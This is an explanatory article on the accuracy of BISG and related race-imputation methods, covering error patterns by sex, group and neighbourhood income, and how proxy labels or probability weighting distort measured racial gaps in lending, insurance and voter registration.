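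Methods other than BISG also often get the race of American Indian and Alaska Native people wrong. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study of 24 states and Puerto Rico in which existing datasets had the wrong race for over 80% of people who identified themselves as members of these groups. Those datasets had used several methods, including imputation, so BISG does not explain all of the errors.

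BISG can't identify Pacific Islanders separately, because the surname table puts them in one category with Asians. If it labels a Samoan applicant "Asian or Pacific Islander", the label counts as correct, though the applicant may have little in common with the Asian people who make up most of that category. The good scores for the combined group therefore mostly reflect accuracy for Asian people.

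Multiracial people have no distinctive surnames or neighbourhoods for the method to use. Who counts as multiracial also depends on which version of the census data is the benchmark. *Understanding the Modified Race File*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, explains that the Census Bureau produces a version without the answer "Some Other Race". In that version, someone who ticked both "Black" and "Some Other Race" is counted as Black only.

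### Surnames that change

BISG can misclassify women who take the surname of a husband of a different race. If a Chinese American woman named Zhou marries a Mr Miller and takes his surname, BISG will probably label her White.

Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, measured this with voter files from six southern states. The test used BIFSG, the version with first names, and gave each voter the most probable label. These are the shares whose label matched their self-reported race:

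| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |

Among Hispanic voters, the gap between men and women was 2.5 points at ages 18 to 25 and 9.7 points at ages 36 to 50, so it widens at about the age when people marry. Among Asian voters, the gap was 5.6 points in the youngest group and 12.6 points at ages 51 to 65.

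Better evidence comes from North Carolina, where old voter files show the surname a woman used before she changed it. Dasanaike took women who had changed their surname since 2005 and lived with a man of another race who had their new surname. The new surname gave the right label for 10.9% of the Hispanic women, and the earlier surname did so for 50.6%. For Asian women, the share classified correctly rose from 13.5% to 40.1%. Among women whose partner was of their own race, the earlier surname did slightly worse than the new one. The comparison is close to ideal because it changes only the surname and keeps each woman's first name and address the same.

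Surnames taken from partners of another race explain only part of the gap between the sexes. About 13% of Asian women and 6% of Hispanic women in the study had such a surname. Leaving them out shrank the gap from 9.6 points to 4.9 among Asian voters, and from 6.8 to 4.0 among Hispanic voters. Divorced and widowed women who kept a married name may account for some of the rest, because the study could identify couples only if they lived at the same address. Naming customs also matter. In a survey reported by Courthouse News, 30% of Hispanic women had kept their own surname, compared with 10% of White women.

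Middle names, where records include them, can partly correct the errors caused by married surnames, because many southern women move their maiden name there when they marry. Among women who shared a partner's surname, the middle name looked like a surname for 42% in North Carolina and Louisiana, but only 15% in Florida. Where such a name was available, using it to classify women with a partner of another race raised accuracy by 42 points for Hispanic women and 27 points for Asian women. Ignoring the married surname also helps these women, but it makes the estimates worse for the larger number of women who married within their group.

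The problem is old. According to *Asian American Ethnic Identification by Surname*, Census Bureau researchers excluded every woman who had ever married when they compiled a list of Spanish surnames from 1990 data. The problem also occurs outside the United States. *Ethnicity estimation using family naming practices* tested Onomap, a name classifier, against UK census answers. Onomap was more accurate for men than for women, and in most ethnic groups the difference appeared only after age 20.

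Dasanaike also looked at estimates of religious sect in Lebanon, where the error comes from the address. A married woman keeps her family name, but the state moves her registration to her husband's home district. Among women registered under another sect, a method combining name and district was right for 29%, while surname alone was right for 52%.

Adoption should cause the same kind of error. If a girl born in Korea is adopted by a White couple named Anderson, her surname suggests that she is White, as does her first name usually and her neighbourhood often. Adding more such clues would only raise the estimated probability that she is White.

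### Groups that the tables leave out

BISG can only assign people to the categories in its surname table. The 2020 table uses federal categories that classify people from the Middle East and North Africa as White, so labeling a Lebanese American White counts as correct in every test described here. A bank that treated Arab customers badly could pass a BISG audit, because those customers would be in the White comparison group.

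The racial categories fit a surname such as Ali poorly. The Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026) quotes the head of its names project, who describes Ali as common in South Asia, East Africa and the Middle East. The table therefore splits people named Ali among Asian, Black and White, and it can't show what many of them may have in common.

BISG also doesn't separate national origins within its categories, so it can't distinguish a Hmong refugee family from Indian software engineers, Haitians from other Black people, or Cubans from other Hispanic people. It counts Black Hispanic people only as Hispanic.

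The Census Bureau (2023) has published 2020 population counts by place for 104 detailed White groups, including Lebanese, for 62 detailed Black groups, and for Middle Eastern and North African people as a whole. But no matching table gives the share of people with each surname who belong to these groups.

Surname lists can fill part of the gap. Researchers applied modern lists of Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean and Filipino surnames to California's censuses from 1920 to 1940. Each list correctly excluded over 99% of people outside its group, but the Chinese list found only 60% to 67% of Chinese residents, and the Korean list did much worse. Chasalow and colleagues developed a way to turn such lists into probabilities and report accuracy and calibration comparable to BISG's, but someone still has to compile a good list for each group.

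In March 2024 the White House budget office revised the federal standard for race data, adding "Middle Eastern or North African" as a separate category and merging the questions on race and Hispanic origin. The surname table that the Census Bureau released in April 2026 still has the old categories because it uses data from the 2020 census, which came before the change.

The 2030 census would be the next chance to produce a table with the new ones. But in September 2026 the Trump administration proposed that the census stop asking about race (NPR, *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, 2026), which Brookings' *The Trump administration wants to eliminate census questions on race* warns would harm Native American rights and funding. If the proposal goes through, the 2030 census will produce neither of the two tables that BISG needs, and its users in the 2030s may have to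 rely on 2020 data on names and neighbourhoods.

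## Why do the errors follow income and neighbourhood?

BISG mislabels Black people far more often in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. This is mainly because many Black and White Americans share surnames, so the address determines the label, and most rich neighbourhoods are mostly White. Several newer methods make fewer of these errors, but some of the pattern remains where researchers have checked the results by income.

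### The evidence from voter files

Argyle and Barber ran BISG on the 2018 voter files of Florida and North Carolina, using each voter's surname, census tract and party registration. They gave each voter the most probable label and compared it with the race the voter had reported. BISG mislabelled about 7% of White voters in each state. It labelled 25% of non-White voters in Florida and 32% in North Carolina as White.

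They then grouped voters by the median income of their tract, in steps of $1,000. For Black voters, the error rate was close to 50% in tracts with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000, and nearly 100% in the richest tracts. The $50,000 to $60,000 tracts weren't especially rich. In North Carolina, the median income of a voter's tract averaged about $62,000 for White voters and $48,000 for Black voters. The error rate for Hispanic voters also rose with income, but less steeply. For White voters it was low overall and highest in the poorest tracts. For Asian voters it was around 50% at all income levels.

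BISG's errors among Black voters in rich tracts came from labelling them White. Argyle and Barber found the same bias when they replaced income with education, home ownership, likelihood of voting or campaign donations. Adding each voter's age and gender to BISG's inputs didn't remove it. Argyle and Barber credit one earlier study with noticing something similar. In 2014, Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane, working for a lenders' trade association, reported that BISG did worse for Black and Hispanic people as incomes and credit scores rose.

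Later tests have also found the income gradient for Black voters. Dasanaike found it in Alabama and South Carolina, and *STRATA* (Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor, 2025) reports it among nearly a million voters from Florida, Georgia and North Carolina. Political activity predicts errors less reliably. In two of the southern states that Dasanaike examined, Black neighbourhoods with high turnout have few residents of other races, and BISG classifies their residents accurately.

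### How shared surnames produce the pattern

With only two groups, BISG's formula comes down to this:

P(Black|s,g) ÷ P(White|s,g) = [P(Black|s) ÷ P(White|s)] × [P(g|Black) ÷ P(g|White)]

The left side is the odds that a person is Black rather than White. The first bracket is the evidence from the surname, and the second is the evidence from the address. A very distinctive surname makes the first bracket so large or so small that few addresses can outweigh it. But 35% of people named Johnson are Black and 59% are White, so the first bracket is 0.59 and the address usually determines the result.

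The second bracket equals the area's ratio of Black to White residents divided by the national ratio, which was 0.19 in 2010. The table applies the formula to someone named Johnson, ignoring all other groups:

| Black share of the tract | Probability that a Johnson is Black | Label | Who gets the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | White | Black Johnsons |
| 20% | 44% | White | Black Johnsons |
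| 30% | 57% | Black | White Johnsons |
| 60% | 82% | Black | White Johnsons |

The label for people named Johnson switches from White to Black when the tract is about 24% Black. It is therefore wrong for every Black Johnson in a tract below that share and every White Johnson in a tract above it. For people named Williams, who are 48% Black and 46% White, the switch happens at about 16%.

Richer tracts tend to have a smaller share of Black residents. As income rises, this share falls below the cutoff for more of the surnames that Black and White people share, and the method then mislabels all the Black people in those tracts with those surnames. In poor tracts with many Black residents, it mislabels White people with shared surnames instead, which fits the errors that Argyle and Barber found among White voters.

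Argyle and Barber use the term "local minorities" for people whose race differs from that of most of their neighbours. In North Carolina, 58% of Black voters lived in a tract where another group was the largest. Among the voters BISG labelled Black, only 33% did.

The formula doesn't include income, so income predicts errors only to the extent that it predicts a tract's racial make-up. Chalavadi and colleagues found a different pattern for Asian voters, whose BISG error rate falls at the highest incomes. This may be because Asian voters in North Carolina lived in richer tracts, on average, than White voters did.

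A bigger sample doesn't remove this bias. In a tract that is 10% Black and 90% White, the formula gives a person named Johnson a 26% chance of being Black. If that is correct and a data file contains 1,000 Johnsons from such tracts, about 260 of them are Black, but BISG labels all 1,000 White. With 100,000 Johnsons, it mislabels about 26,000. Random errors tend to cancel out as a sample grows, but these don't, because they all count Black people as White.

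Better data wouldn't help these people either. Chasalow and colleagues describe an "oracle classifier", a hypothetical method that uses the true probability of each race for every combination of surname and place. It would still label all 1,000 Johnsons White, because White is the best single guess for each combination of surname and place in this example. Probability weighting would give the correct total of about 260 Black people, but without identifying which individuals are Black.

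### Zero counts and missing surnames

Some of BISG's errors do come from gaps in the census data: blocks where the census counted nobody of the voter's race (zero-count blocks), and surnames missing from the table. Imai (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Addressing census data problems in race imputation*, reports BISG's AUC in six southern states with and without each problem:

| | All voters | Without zero-count blocks | Surname in the table | Surname not in the table |
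|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.898 | 0.892 | 0.903 | 0.794 |
| Black | 0.917 | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.855 |
| Hispanic | 0.919 | 0.949 | 0.922 | 0.781 |
| Asian | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.823 | 0.713 |

Excluding voters on zero-count blocks makes a big difference for Asian voters and hardly any for Black voters. The error rates in the main paper by Imai and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many BISG errors involve zero-count blocks or surnames missing from the table. About 43% of mislabelled Asian voters lived on a block with a zero count for their group, compared with 26% of mislabelled Hispanic voters and 11% of mislabelled Black voters. The shares with a missing surname are 26%, 14% and 6%, respectively. The two problems together therefore affect fewer than a fifth of the errors for Black voters, the group with the steepest income gradient.

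Fully Bayesian BISG (fBISG) deals with the zero counts, and larger name tables built from voter files deal with most of the missing surnames. These are the shares of voters who got the wrong label under each version:

| | BISG | fBISG | fBISG with first, middle and extra last names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | 27% | 21% | 18% |
| Hispanic voters | 19% | 17% | 12% |
| Asian voters | 50% | 40% | 30% |
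| Non-White voters labelled White | 26% | 19% | 16% |

The starting point for Black voters is a little uncertain, since the same paper reports a 36% error rate for BISG in its analysis of zero counts. For Asian voters, the AUC rises from 0.82 to 0.91 with fBISG and to 0.94 with the extra names. The extra names make calibration somewhat worse for Hispanic and Asian voters. Imai and colleagues don't break down their results by income, so these gains could be spread evenly across rich and poor areas or concentrated in either.

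Dasanaike and Imai checked their embedding method by income, but mainly for voters whose surnames are missing from the census table. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 if the person belongs to the group, 0 if not), so lower is better. Among these voters, standard BISG was least accurate in the richest tracts for Black and Hispanic people and in the poorest tracts for White people. The version of the embedding method that takes the whole name as input had the lowest scores at every income level, and its scores varied much less with income.

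The paper concludes that the income-related errors come largely from the uninformative default that BISG uses for unlisted surnames. This is probably right for people with unlisted surnames, but the default can't be the main source of errors for Black voters in general. Only about 8% of Black voters in the paper's sample have an unlisted surname, while BISG mislabelled about a third of Black voters in Argyle and Barber's test. Even if BISG mislabelled every Black voter with an unlisted surname, that would explain less than a quarter of those errors.

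The method's effect on tract totals is similarly limited. Among North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, it cut the average error in a tract's estimated Black share from 10.0 percentage points to 5.3. Among all voters in the state, the error fell only from 7.9 to 7.5. When Dasanaike and Imai also applied the whole-name model to people with listed surnames, predictions improved only modestly.

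### Surnames that cluster by place

BISG also goes wrong because surnames cluster geographically within racial groups, as Korean and Chinese surnames do around New York. To test how much this matters, Greengard and Gelman built BISG's tables from Florida's voter file and then ran BISG on the same voters. The tables were exactly right for this population, so all the errors had to come from BISG's assumption that surname and place are independent within each group.

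The statewide totals were accurate to within about 2% for every group, but the county totals were much less accurate. BISG undercounted Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90% of counties, and by at least a quarter in 40% of counties. It also undercounted Hispanic voters in most counties. This may be because Hispanic people in mostly White counties have less distinctively Hispanic surnames than those in Miami, but the paper doesn't test that explanation.

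Greengard and Gelman's correction adds a third table of how many people with each surname live in each county. Voter files can supply these counts even in states that don't record race. A procedure called raking then repeatedly rescales BISG's estimates until they match both these counts and a survey estimate of each racial group's share of the state's voters.

In Spokane County, Washington, which is about 2% Asian, BISG gives a person named Lee a 27% chance of being Asian or Pacific Islander. The calibrated version gives 11%, according to *all the little decisions we have to make* (2025), a blog post about the software.

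Raking cut the mean absolute error in the estimated sizes of racial groups from 10% to 4% in Florida and from 7% to 3% in North Carolina, and it improved calibration. But it hardly changed the accuracy of estimates for particular surnames in particular counties. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible), their average error went from 0.327 to 0.323 in Florida and from 0.382 to 0.383 in North Carolina.

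The tests used whole counties as the area and did not include income. Since a county usually contains both rich and poor tracts, its totals can be right while the errors inside it still follow income. Raking could be applied to tracts, but the county results don't show whether this would make the errors follow income less closely.

### Models that learn from neighbourhood data

To reduce these errors, Argyle and Barber fed BISG's probabilities into a random forest, together with each voter's party, age, sex and donation history and data on their neighbourhood's population, racial make-up and economic status. They trained it on Florida voters, giving extra weight to smaller groups, and tested it in North Carolina. The share of Black voters who were mislabelled fell from 34% to 27%. In tracts with a median income of around $80,000 to $100,000, it fell by nearly half. This weakened the link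 between income and error but didn't remove it.

Some of this gain comes from labelling more people Black. The share of non-Black voters wrongly labelled Black rose from 5.1% to 6.5%. Given North Carolina's racial mix, that is about two extra false "Black" labels for every three additional Black voters the model correctly identified. This may be worthwhile, depending on the use. The larger drawback is that mortgage and small-business loan files don't normally contain a borrower's party or donation history, as Chalavadi and colleagues point out.

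Chalavadi and colleagues' own model, which grew out of one called LSTM+Geo, needs only a name and an address. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of neural network designed for sequences, reads the name letter by letter. The model combines the result with 13 census figures on the racial make-up, income and population of the person's block group and tract, and a set of decision trees then adjusts the prediction. The training data covered about 19 million voters and small-business borrowers. The test used 981,288 other voters from Florida, Georgia and North Carolina:

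| Method | Non-White voters labelled White | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BISG | 28.0% | 82.3% |
| BISG with first names | 31.2% | 85.9% |
| LSTM, name only | 23.5% | 85.8% |
| Argyle and Barber's random forest | 22.7% | 82.2% |
| STRATA | 17.8% | 88.8% |

STRATA's error rates are also lower than BISG's across much of the income range and vary less with income, most clearly for Black voters. Chalavadi and colleagues say their design reduces this bias without eliminating it. The model still labelled 19% of Black voters as White.

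Its probabilities are better than its labels for estimating racial totals by income band. When Chalavadi and colleagues divided tracts into ten income bands and added up the probabilities in each, the estimated racial shares were typically off by 0.25 percentage points, compared with 1.81 points for labels.

The comparison with BISG is probably too favourable to STRATA. STRATA was trained on voters from the same three states used in the test, while BISG used national tables. The BISG figures also cover only the 90% of voters whose surnames its software could find, or 78% when first names were also used. The company behind STRATA sells it. The paper's first version gave BISG's rate of false White labels as 41.8%, but the revised version retracts that figure because it came from a different experiment.

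There is some evidence that the approach works elsewhere. Versions trained only on southern voters correctly classified about 85% of small-business borrowers nationwide, but that test didn't include BISG.

Adding neighbourhood data to the name-only network cut the share of non-White voters labelled White from 23.5% to 18.4%. Dropping addresses to avoid the income gradient could therefore produce more false White labels overall.

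### What the repairs leave

Dropping the address wouldn't remove the gradient for everyone, because names also vary with income. Dasanaike found that Hispanic people whose names look more like White people's names tend to live in richer neighbourhoods, so a method that uses only names will tend to miss more Hispanic people there. Bigger name tables can't fix this if those names really are more common among White people. Language models sometimes have a steeper gradient than BISG for Hispanic voters, although theirs is flatter for Black voters.

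Marriage probably adds to the problem. A Hispanic woman who takes a White husband's surname may also be more likely than other Hispanic women to live in a mostly White area, so her surname and address would both wrongly suggest that she is White. Dasanaike suggests treating a married woman's surname as evidence of her husband's race, then using intermarriage rates to estimate hers. This keeps more useful information than ignoring the surname, particularly for women who married within their own group, but the husband's surname can still skew the estimate of the wife's race.

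For Black people, the biggest remaining cause is that their names and addresses overlap with those of White people. For example, a Black woman named Mary Johnson might live in a suburb that is 5% Black. Most people with her name in such suburbs are White, so a well-calibrated method that has only her name and address should rate her as probably White. More distinctive information, such as an unusual middle name, could change the estimate, but many people's records contain none.

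## What do wrong labels do to a measured racial gap?

Wrong labels can make a measured racial gap smaller or larger than the true gap. Industry and academic researchers who tested BISG on mortgage data found that it exaggerated gaps between White and minority borrowers, while other studies found that similar proxies shrank them. Both results are possible because wrong labels have two opposing effects. Putting people of different races under one label makes the groups' averages more alike, which shrinks the gap. But the errors also vary with neighbourhood and income, so people labelled Black tend to live in poorer places than Black people as a whole, which widens the gap. The net result depends mostly on whether the outcome differs by race within neighbourhoods or mainly between neighbourhoods.

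### Inside one neighbourhood

The shrinking is easiest to see among people who live in the same place. Suppose a lender approves 70% of the White applicants in a neighbourhood and 60% of the Black applicants, a gap of 10 points. An analyst who has only their names labels each applicant White or Black. Of the people labelled White, 15% are really Black, and of the people labelled Black, 20% are really White. The approval rates by label are then:

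- **Labelled White:** 0.85 × 70% + 0.15 × 60% = 68.5%
- **Labelled Black:** 0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 70% = 62%

The measured gap is 6.5 points. Chasalow and colleagues prove the general rule for two groups:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of people labelled White who are Black − share of people labelled Black who are White)

This shrinkage is called attenuation. Here the multiplier is 1 − 0.15 − 0.20 = 0.65. It depends on each label's precision, the share of people given the label who belong to that group. In this setting, wrong labels can hide a disparity but can't create one, because the measured gap is zero whenever the true gap is zero.

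The proof assumes that names are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and neighbourhood. Chasalow and colleagues show that without this assumption, the measured gap can be too large or too small. For example, suppose 100 White and 100 Black people apply for loans in one neighbourhood. The White applicants are all labelled correctly, and the lender approves 80% of them. Half the Black applicants are labelled Black, and the lender approves 50% of them. The other half are labelled White because of their names, and the lender approves 80% of them. The true approval rate for Black applicants is 65%, so the true gap is 15 points. But the approval rate is 50% for people labelled Black and 80% for people labelled White, so the measured gap is 30 points, twice the true one.

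Names could plausibly matter in this way because a lender might react to the name itself, or because Black families with less distinctive names might be better off.

### Across neighbourhoods

A real dataset covers many neighbourhoods, and where people live affects both their label and their outcome. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) analyses how this affects a measured gap, using an example of two neighbourhoods, one rich and one poor, with 100 applicants each. In the rich one, 70 applicants belong to an advantaged group A and 30 to a disadvantaged group B. In the poor one, 30 belong to A and 70 to B. The analyst knows only where people live, and so labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B.

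The first two rows of this table are their examples. The third row is the second with the two groups' approval rates swapped. The last column shows the result of probability weighting, which counts each applicant in the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B, and each applicant in the poor one as 0.3 of an A and 0.7 of a B.

| Lending policy | True gap (A minus B) | Gap from labels | Gap from weighting |
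|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours B: 80% against 70% in the rich neighbourhood, 30% against 20% in the poor one | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Favours A: 80% against 70% in the rich neighbourhood, 30% against 20% in the poor one | 30 | 54 | 22 |

In the first row, the lender treats neighbours identically. The labels still more than double the racial gap because they move every successful B into group A and every unsuccessful A into group B, which makes the measured gap equal to the gap between the neighbourhoods.

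Chen and colleagues derive a formula for the error in each group's estimated rate. It has three terms, but it simplifies to two:

estimated rate − true rate = (1 − precision) × D1 − (1 − recall) × D2

- **D1** compares people with the same label. It is the rate for outsiders who wrongly got the group's label, minus the rate for members who rightly got it.
- **D2** compares members of the same group. It is the rate for members who didn't get the label, minus the rate for those who did.

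In the third row, precision and recall are both 70% for group B. Outsiders labelled B have an approval rate of 30%, compared with 20% for real Bs in the same neighbourhood, so D1 is 10 points. Bs in the rich neighbourhood have a rate of 70%, compared with 20% for those in the poor one, so D2 is 50 points. The error is 0.3 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −12 points, so B's estimated rate is 23% instead of the true 35%. The same calculation for A gives +12 points, so the gap grows by 24 points.

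D1 produces the attenuation in the single neighbourhood, and D2 produces the exaggeration. In the proof by Chasalow and colleagues, D2 was zero because neither name nor place could affect the outcome. D2 is large when members of a group who live among people like themselves have much worse outcomes than members who don't. BISG creates this kind of difference because it tends to label Black people in rich neighbourhoods White.

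### The choice of threshold

Requiring a probability of 80% or 90% before giving a label leaves many people out. This usually raises precision and lowers recall, so D1 matters less and D2 matters more. The people still labelled "Black" also come from more heavily Black neighbourhoods, which are often poorer. A strict threshold can therefore exaggerate the measured gap even more.

Chen and colleagues tested this on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The public data leave out names, so they used only the racial make-up of the applicant's census tract as a proxy. Labels exaggerated the White–Black and White–Hispanic gaps in approval rates because the estimated rates for Black and Hispanic applicants were too low, while the rate for White applicants was about right. Higher thresholds generally exaggerated the gaps more. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% also increased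 the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

The estimate was closer at the lower threshold, 50%, because two errors happened to offset each other more. White applicants had higher approval rates than Black and Hispanic applicants in the same kinds of tract, which lowered the estimate, while differences between tracts raised it. The errors might not offset each other this way in another dataset, so the lower threshold isn't necessarily better. Without people's actual race, an analyst can't tell which threshold comes closest.

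For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, the labels could overstate or understate the gap. Chen and colleagues attribute this to Asian applicants living in more mixed areas and having incomes closer to those of White applicants.

A proxy based only on tract is cruder than BISG, so the size of these errors can't tell us how large BISG's would be. The direction may be the same, especially for Black borrowers, whose labels depend heavily on address. Chen and colleagues think place explains most, if not all, of the exaggeration that others found with BISG. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it with their data.

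### What weighting gets wrong

Weighting had the opposite problem in the mortgage data: it understated the gaps. Chen and colleagues show that its error comes from a single source:

estimated rate − true rate = −(average covariance between group membership and outcome, among people with the same proxy information) ÷ (the group's share of the population)

The covariance is positive if members of the group do better than other people with the same name and address, and negative if they do worse. Weighting can't detect this difference because it gives everyone with the same name and address the same weights, so every race gets the same average outcome among those people.

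In the third row of the table, A's approval rate is 10 points above B's in each neighbourhood. The covariance in each is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.021, and dividing by A's share of the population, which is half, gives 0.042. The estimate is therefore 4.2 points too low for A and 4.2 points too high for B, which reduces the measured gap from 30 points to about 22. In the first row, neighbours have the same outcome whatever their race, so the covariance is zero and weighting gives the right answer.

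Most mortgage applicants lived in tracts where White people had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, which explains the understated gaps. If a lender discriminates by treating Black applicants worse than White applicants with the same surname and address, weighting misses part of the resulting gap.

Weighting gives the right gap when the race estimate uses everything through which race could affect the outcome. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a manager who reads job applications but never meets the applicants. Weighting works in this case if the estimate uses everything in the application that influences the manager. It also works for an algorithm's decisions if the estimate uses all of the algorithm's inputs.

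### Car insurance in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues measured the two effects separately in a regression, the usual tool for audits of lending and insurance prices. With nothing but race in it, a regression gives the difference between each group's average price and the White average. If proxy labels replace reported race, the average for each label becomes a mixture:

average for a label = the sum, over the true groups, of (the group's share of people with that label) × (the group's true average)

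This holds if the errors are unrelated to price within each group. If they are related, the regression picks that up as well.

The test covers 1,851,858 licensed drivers on North Carolina's voter file, from the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters. Xin and colleagues gave each of them a price from an insurance website: the average monthly premium for their ZIP code, age group and sex. The website's quotes are all for the same imaginary driver, who has a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. The labels come from BIFSG, the version of BISG that also uses first names, and each voter gets the most probable one. The columns show reported race:

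| Label | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 17,907 | 448 | 380 | 6,298 | 1,815 | 67% |
| Black | 1,836 | 280,480 | 3,983 | 11,346 | 82,036 | 74% |
| Hispanic | 1,087 | 2,765 | 74,506 | 6,997 | 15,313 | 74% |
| Other | 4,089 | 10,060 | 2,496 | 7,327 | 12,737 | 20% |
| White | 6,533 | 140,072 | 12,409 | 22,671 | 1,126,267 | 86% |
| **Total** | 31,452 | 433,825 | 93,774 | 54,639 | 1,238,168 | |
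| **Recall** | 57% | 65% | 79% | 13% | 91% | |

The 73.9% in the paper's last column, "accuracy", is precision, the share of voters labelled Black who are Black. The paper mistakenly concludes that the method classifies 73.9% of Black voters correctly. That share is recall, which the same counts put at 280,480 ÷ 433,825, or about 65%.

The errors between Black and White voters were uneven, though the paper describes them as comparatively balanced. The method labelled 140,072 Black voters White, 71% more than the 82,036 White voters it labelled Black. As a result, the labels understate the number of Black voters by 12%.

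The paper's proof that mislabeling must reduce the spread between group averages assumes that equal numbers of people are mislabeled in each direction. The conclusion holds without that assumption, because each label's average is an average of the true groups' averages, and averaging can't increase the spread.

The table below gives the resulting gaps, in dollars a month above the White average. For the "mixing alone" column, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for their reported race before comparing the labels. Everyone of the same reported race then has the same premium, so the gap no longer depends on which of them get the wrong label.

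| | Reported race | Mixing alone | Proxy race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

The $1.71 figure follows from the error table. People labelled Black are 74% Black and 22% White, with a few others, so their average is $2.08 above the true White average. People labelled White include 140,072 Black voters, who help raise that label's average by $0.37. The difference is $1.71. For Black and White voters alone, the two-group rule that Chasalow and colleagues prove gives a similar figure, $1.76.

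With the actual premiums, the Black gap is $3.42, 29% more than the true gap. The difference between $1.71 and $3.42 comes from labelling errors that are correlated with price. Black voters labelled White are likely to live in Whiter ZIP codes, where premiums are lower, and White voters labelled Black are likely to live in ZIP codes with more Black residents, where premiums are higher. Xin and colleagues first describe the difference as residual noise, but random noise should be tiny with 1.85 million people.

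A second experiment supports this explanation. It compares the number of people given each label in a ZIP code with the number who reported that race. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had above the number expected from the statewide average, the labels overcounted Black voters by about 22 more than in an average ZIP code. Controlling for income, poverty and unemployment reduced this extra overcount to 18. Calling it an overcount assumes that the miscount is labelled minus true. The paper defines it as true minus labelled, but its averages match the error table only the other way round.

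The miscounts that racial make-up didn't explain were also correlated with premiums. This evidence is weaker, because there were only 100 ZIP codes and the result for Black voters was significant only at the 5% level.

Audits usually compare prices after adjusting for legitimate differences. Xin and colleagues did so first for age and sex, and then also for the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment:

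| | Reported race, age and sex | Proxy race, age and sex | Reported race, all controls | Proxy race, all controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 1.40 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Black | 2.55 | 3.26 | 1.74 | 2.27 |
| Hispanic | 1.49 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Other | 1.76 | 1.77 | 1.34 | 1.39 |

The controls reduce the Black gap but not the proxy's exaggeration of it, which is 28% with controls for age and sex and 31% with all the controls. The proxy gets the other gaps nearly right. The paper describes the adjusted Asian gap as more strongly compressed by the proxy, but the difference is about a cent. Adding neighbourhood data to the regression didn't correct the error in the Black gap, which was the largest, even though the labelling errors follow neighbourhood.

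The premiums are an extreme case because they depend only on ZIP code, age and sex, so any racial gap must come from differences in those three. This is close to the example of the lender that approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood, where labels exaggerate the gap most and weighting should work well if the probabilities are calibrated. Xin and colleagues didn't test weighting. A real insurer also uses credit and driving records, which can differ by race among neighbours, so labels might exaggerate its gaps less.

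### An outcome that differs among neighbours

Party registration is a good example of the opposite situation. Black voters in North Carolina are far more likely than White voters to register as Democrats, even when they live in the same area. McCartan and colleagues ran BISG on a random sample of one million voters from the state's October 2022 file, using census blocks where they could. It gave 79.6% of the voters the right label, but both standard ways of measuring the gap failed badly:

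| Method | Black–White gap in Democratic registration |
|---|---|
| Reported race | 54.6 points |
| Labels | 32.5 points |
| Probability weighting | 24.1 points |

Weighting did worse than labels here, although it had a smaller average error (1.0 percentage points against 2.3) when Chasalow and colleagues estimated the racial make-up of Florida's electorate. Estimating make-up requires only the right number of people in each group, but measuring a gap also requires assigning people's outcomes to the right groups, and calibrated probabilities don't guarantee that.

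So an analyst can't assume that replacing labels with weights corrects the measured gap. This applies to labels or probabilities from any source, including language models. Better predictions should bring the estimates closer to the true gap, but a high accuracy rate alone doesn't show how close they are.

### Bounds instead of a single number

One response is to estimate a range for the gap instead of a single number. Kallus and colleagues show that proxy data generally can't determine a racial gap, because many gaps fit the same data equally well. They calculate the smallest and largest gaps that fit.

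In the two-neighbourhood example, the lender in the table's second row favours B. The analyst knows that the rich neighbourhood has 70 As, 30 Bs and 73 approvals, and that the poor one has 30 As, 70 Bs and 27 approvals, but doesn't know who was approved.

- **Rich neighbourhood:** at most 30 of the 73 approvals can have gone to Bs, so As got between 43 and 70.
- **Poor neighbourhood:** As could have got anywhere from none of the 27 approvals to all of them.

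Across both neighbourhoods, group A got between 43 and 97 of the 100 approvals. With 100 people in each group, the gap could be anywhere from −14 to +94 points. That range includes the true gap of 10, but it doesn't show which group was approved more often. Adding surnames would narrow the range for people with names like Garcia or Zhou, which leave little doubt about a person's race, but it would stay wide for people named Johnson.

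Assumptions can narrow the range further. If A does at least as well as B among people with the same name and address, A's true advantage is at least as large as the weighted estimate. This assumption is true in the table's third row, where the estimate of 22 is below the true gap of 30, but false in the second row, where the estimate of 18 is above the true gap of 10. An analyst therefore needs some outside reason to believe the assumption.

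Xin and colleagues note that *Measuring and mitigating racial disparities in tax audits* (Elzayn et al., 2025) also used bounds to study racial differences in audit rates. Bounds suit questions like this because even a wide range can be useful. If the whole range is above zero, there is a gap, even if its exact size is unknown.

### Using surnames to recover the gap

McCartan and colleagues propose Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), which does give a single number. It uses BISG's probabilities and measures how the outcome varies across surnames within one place.

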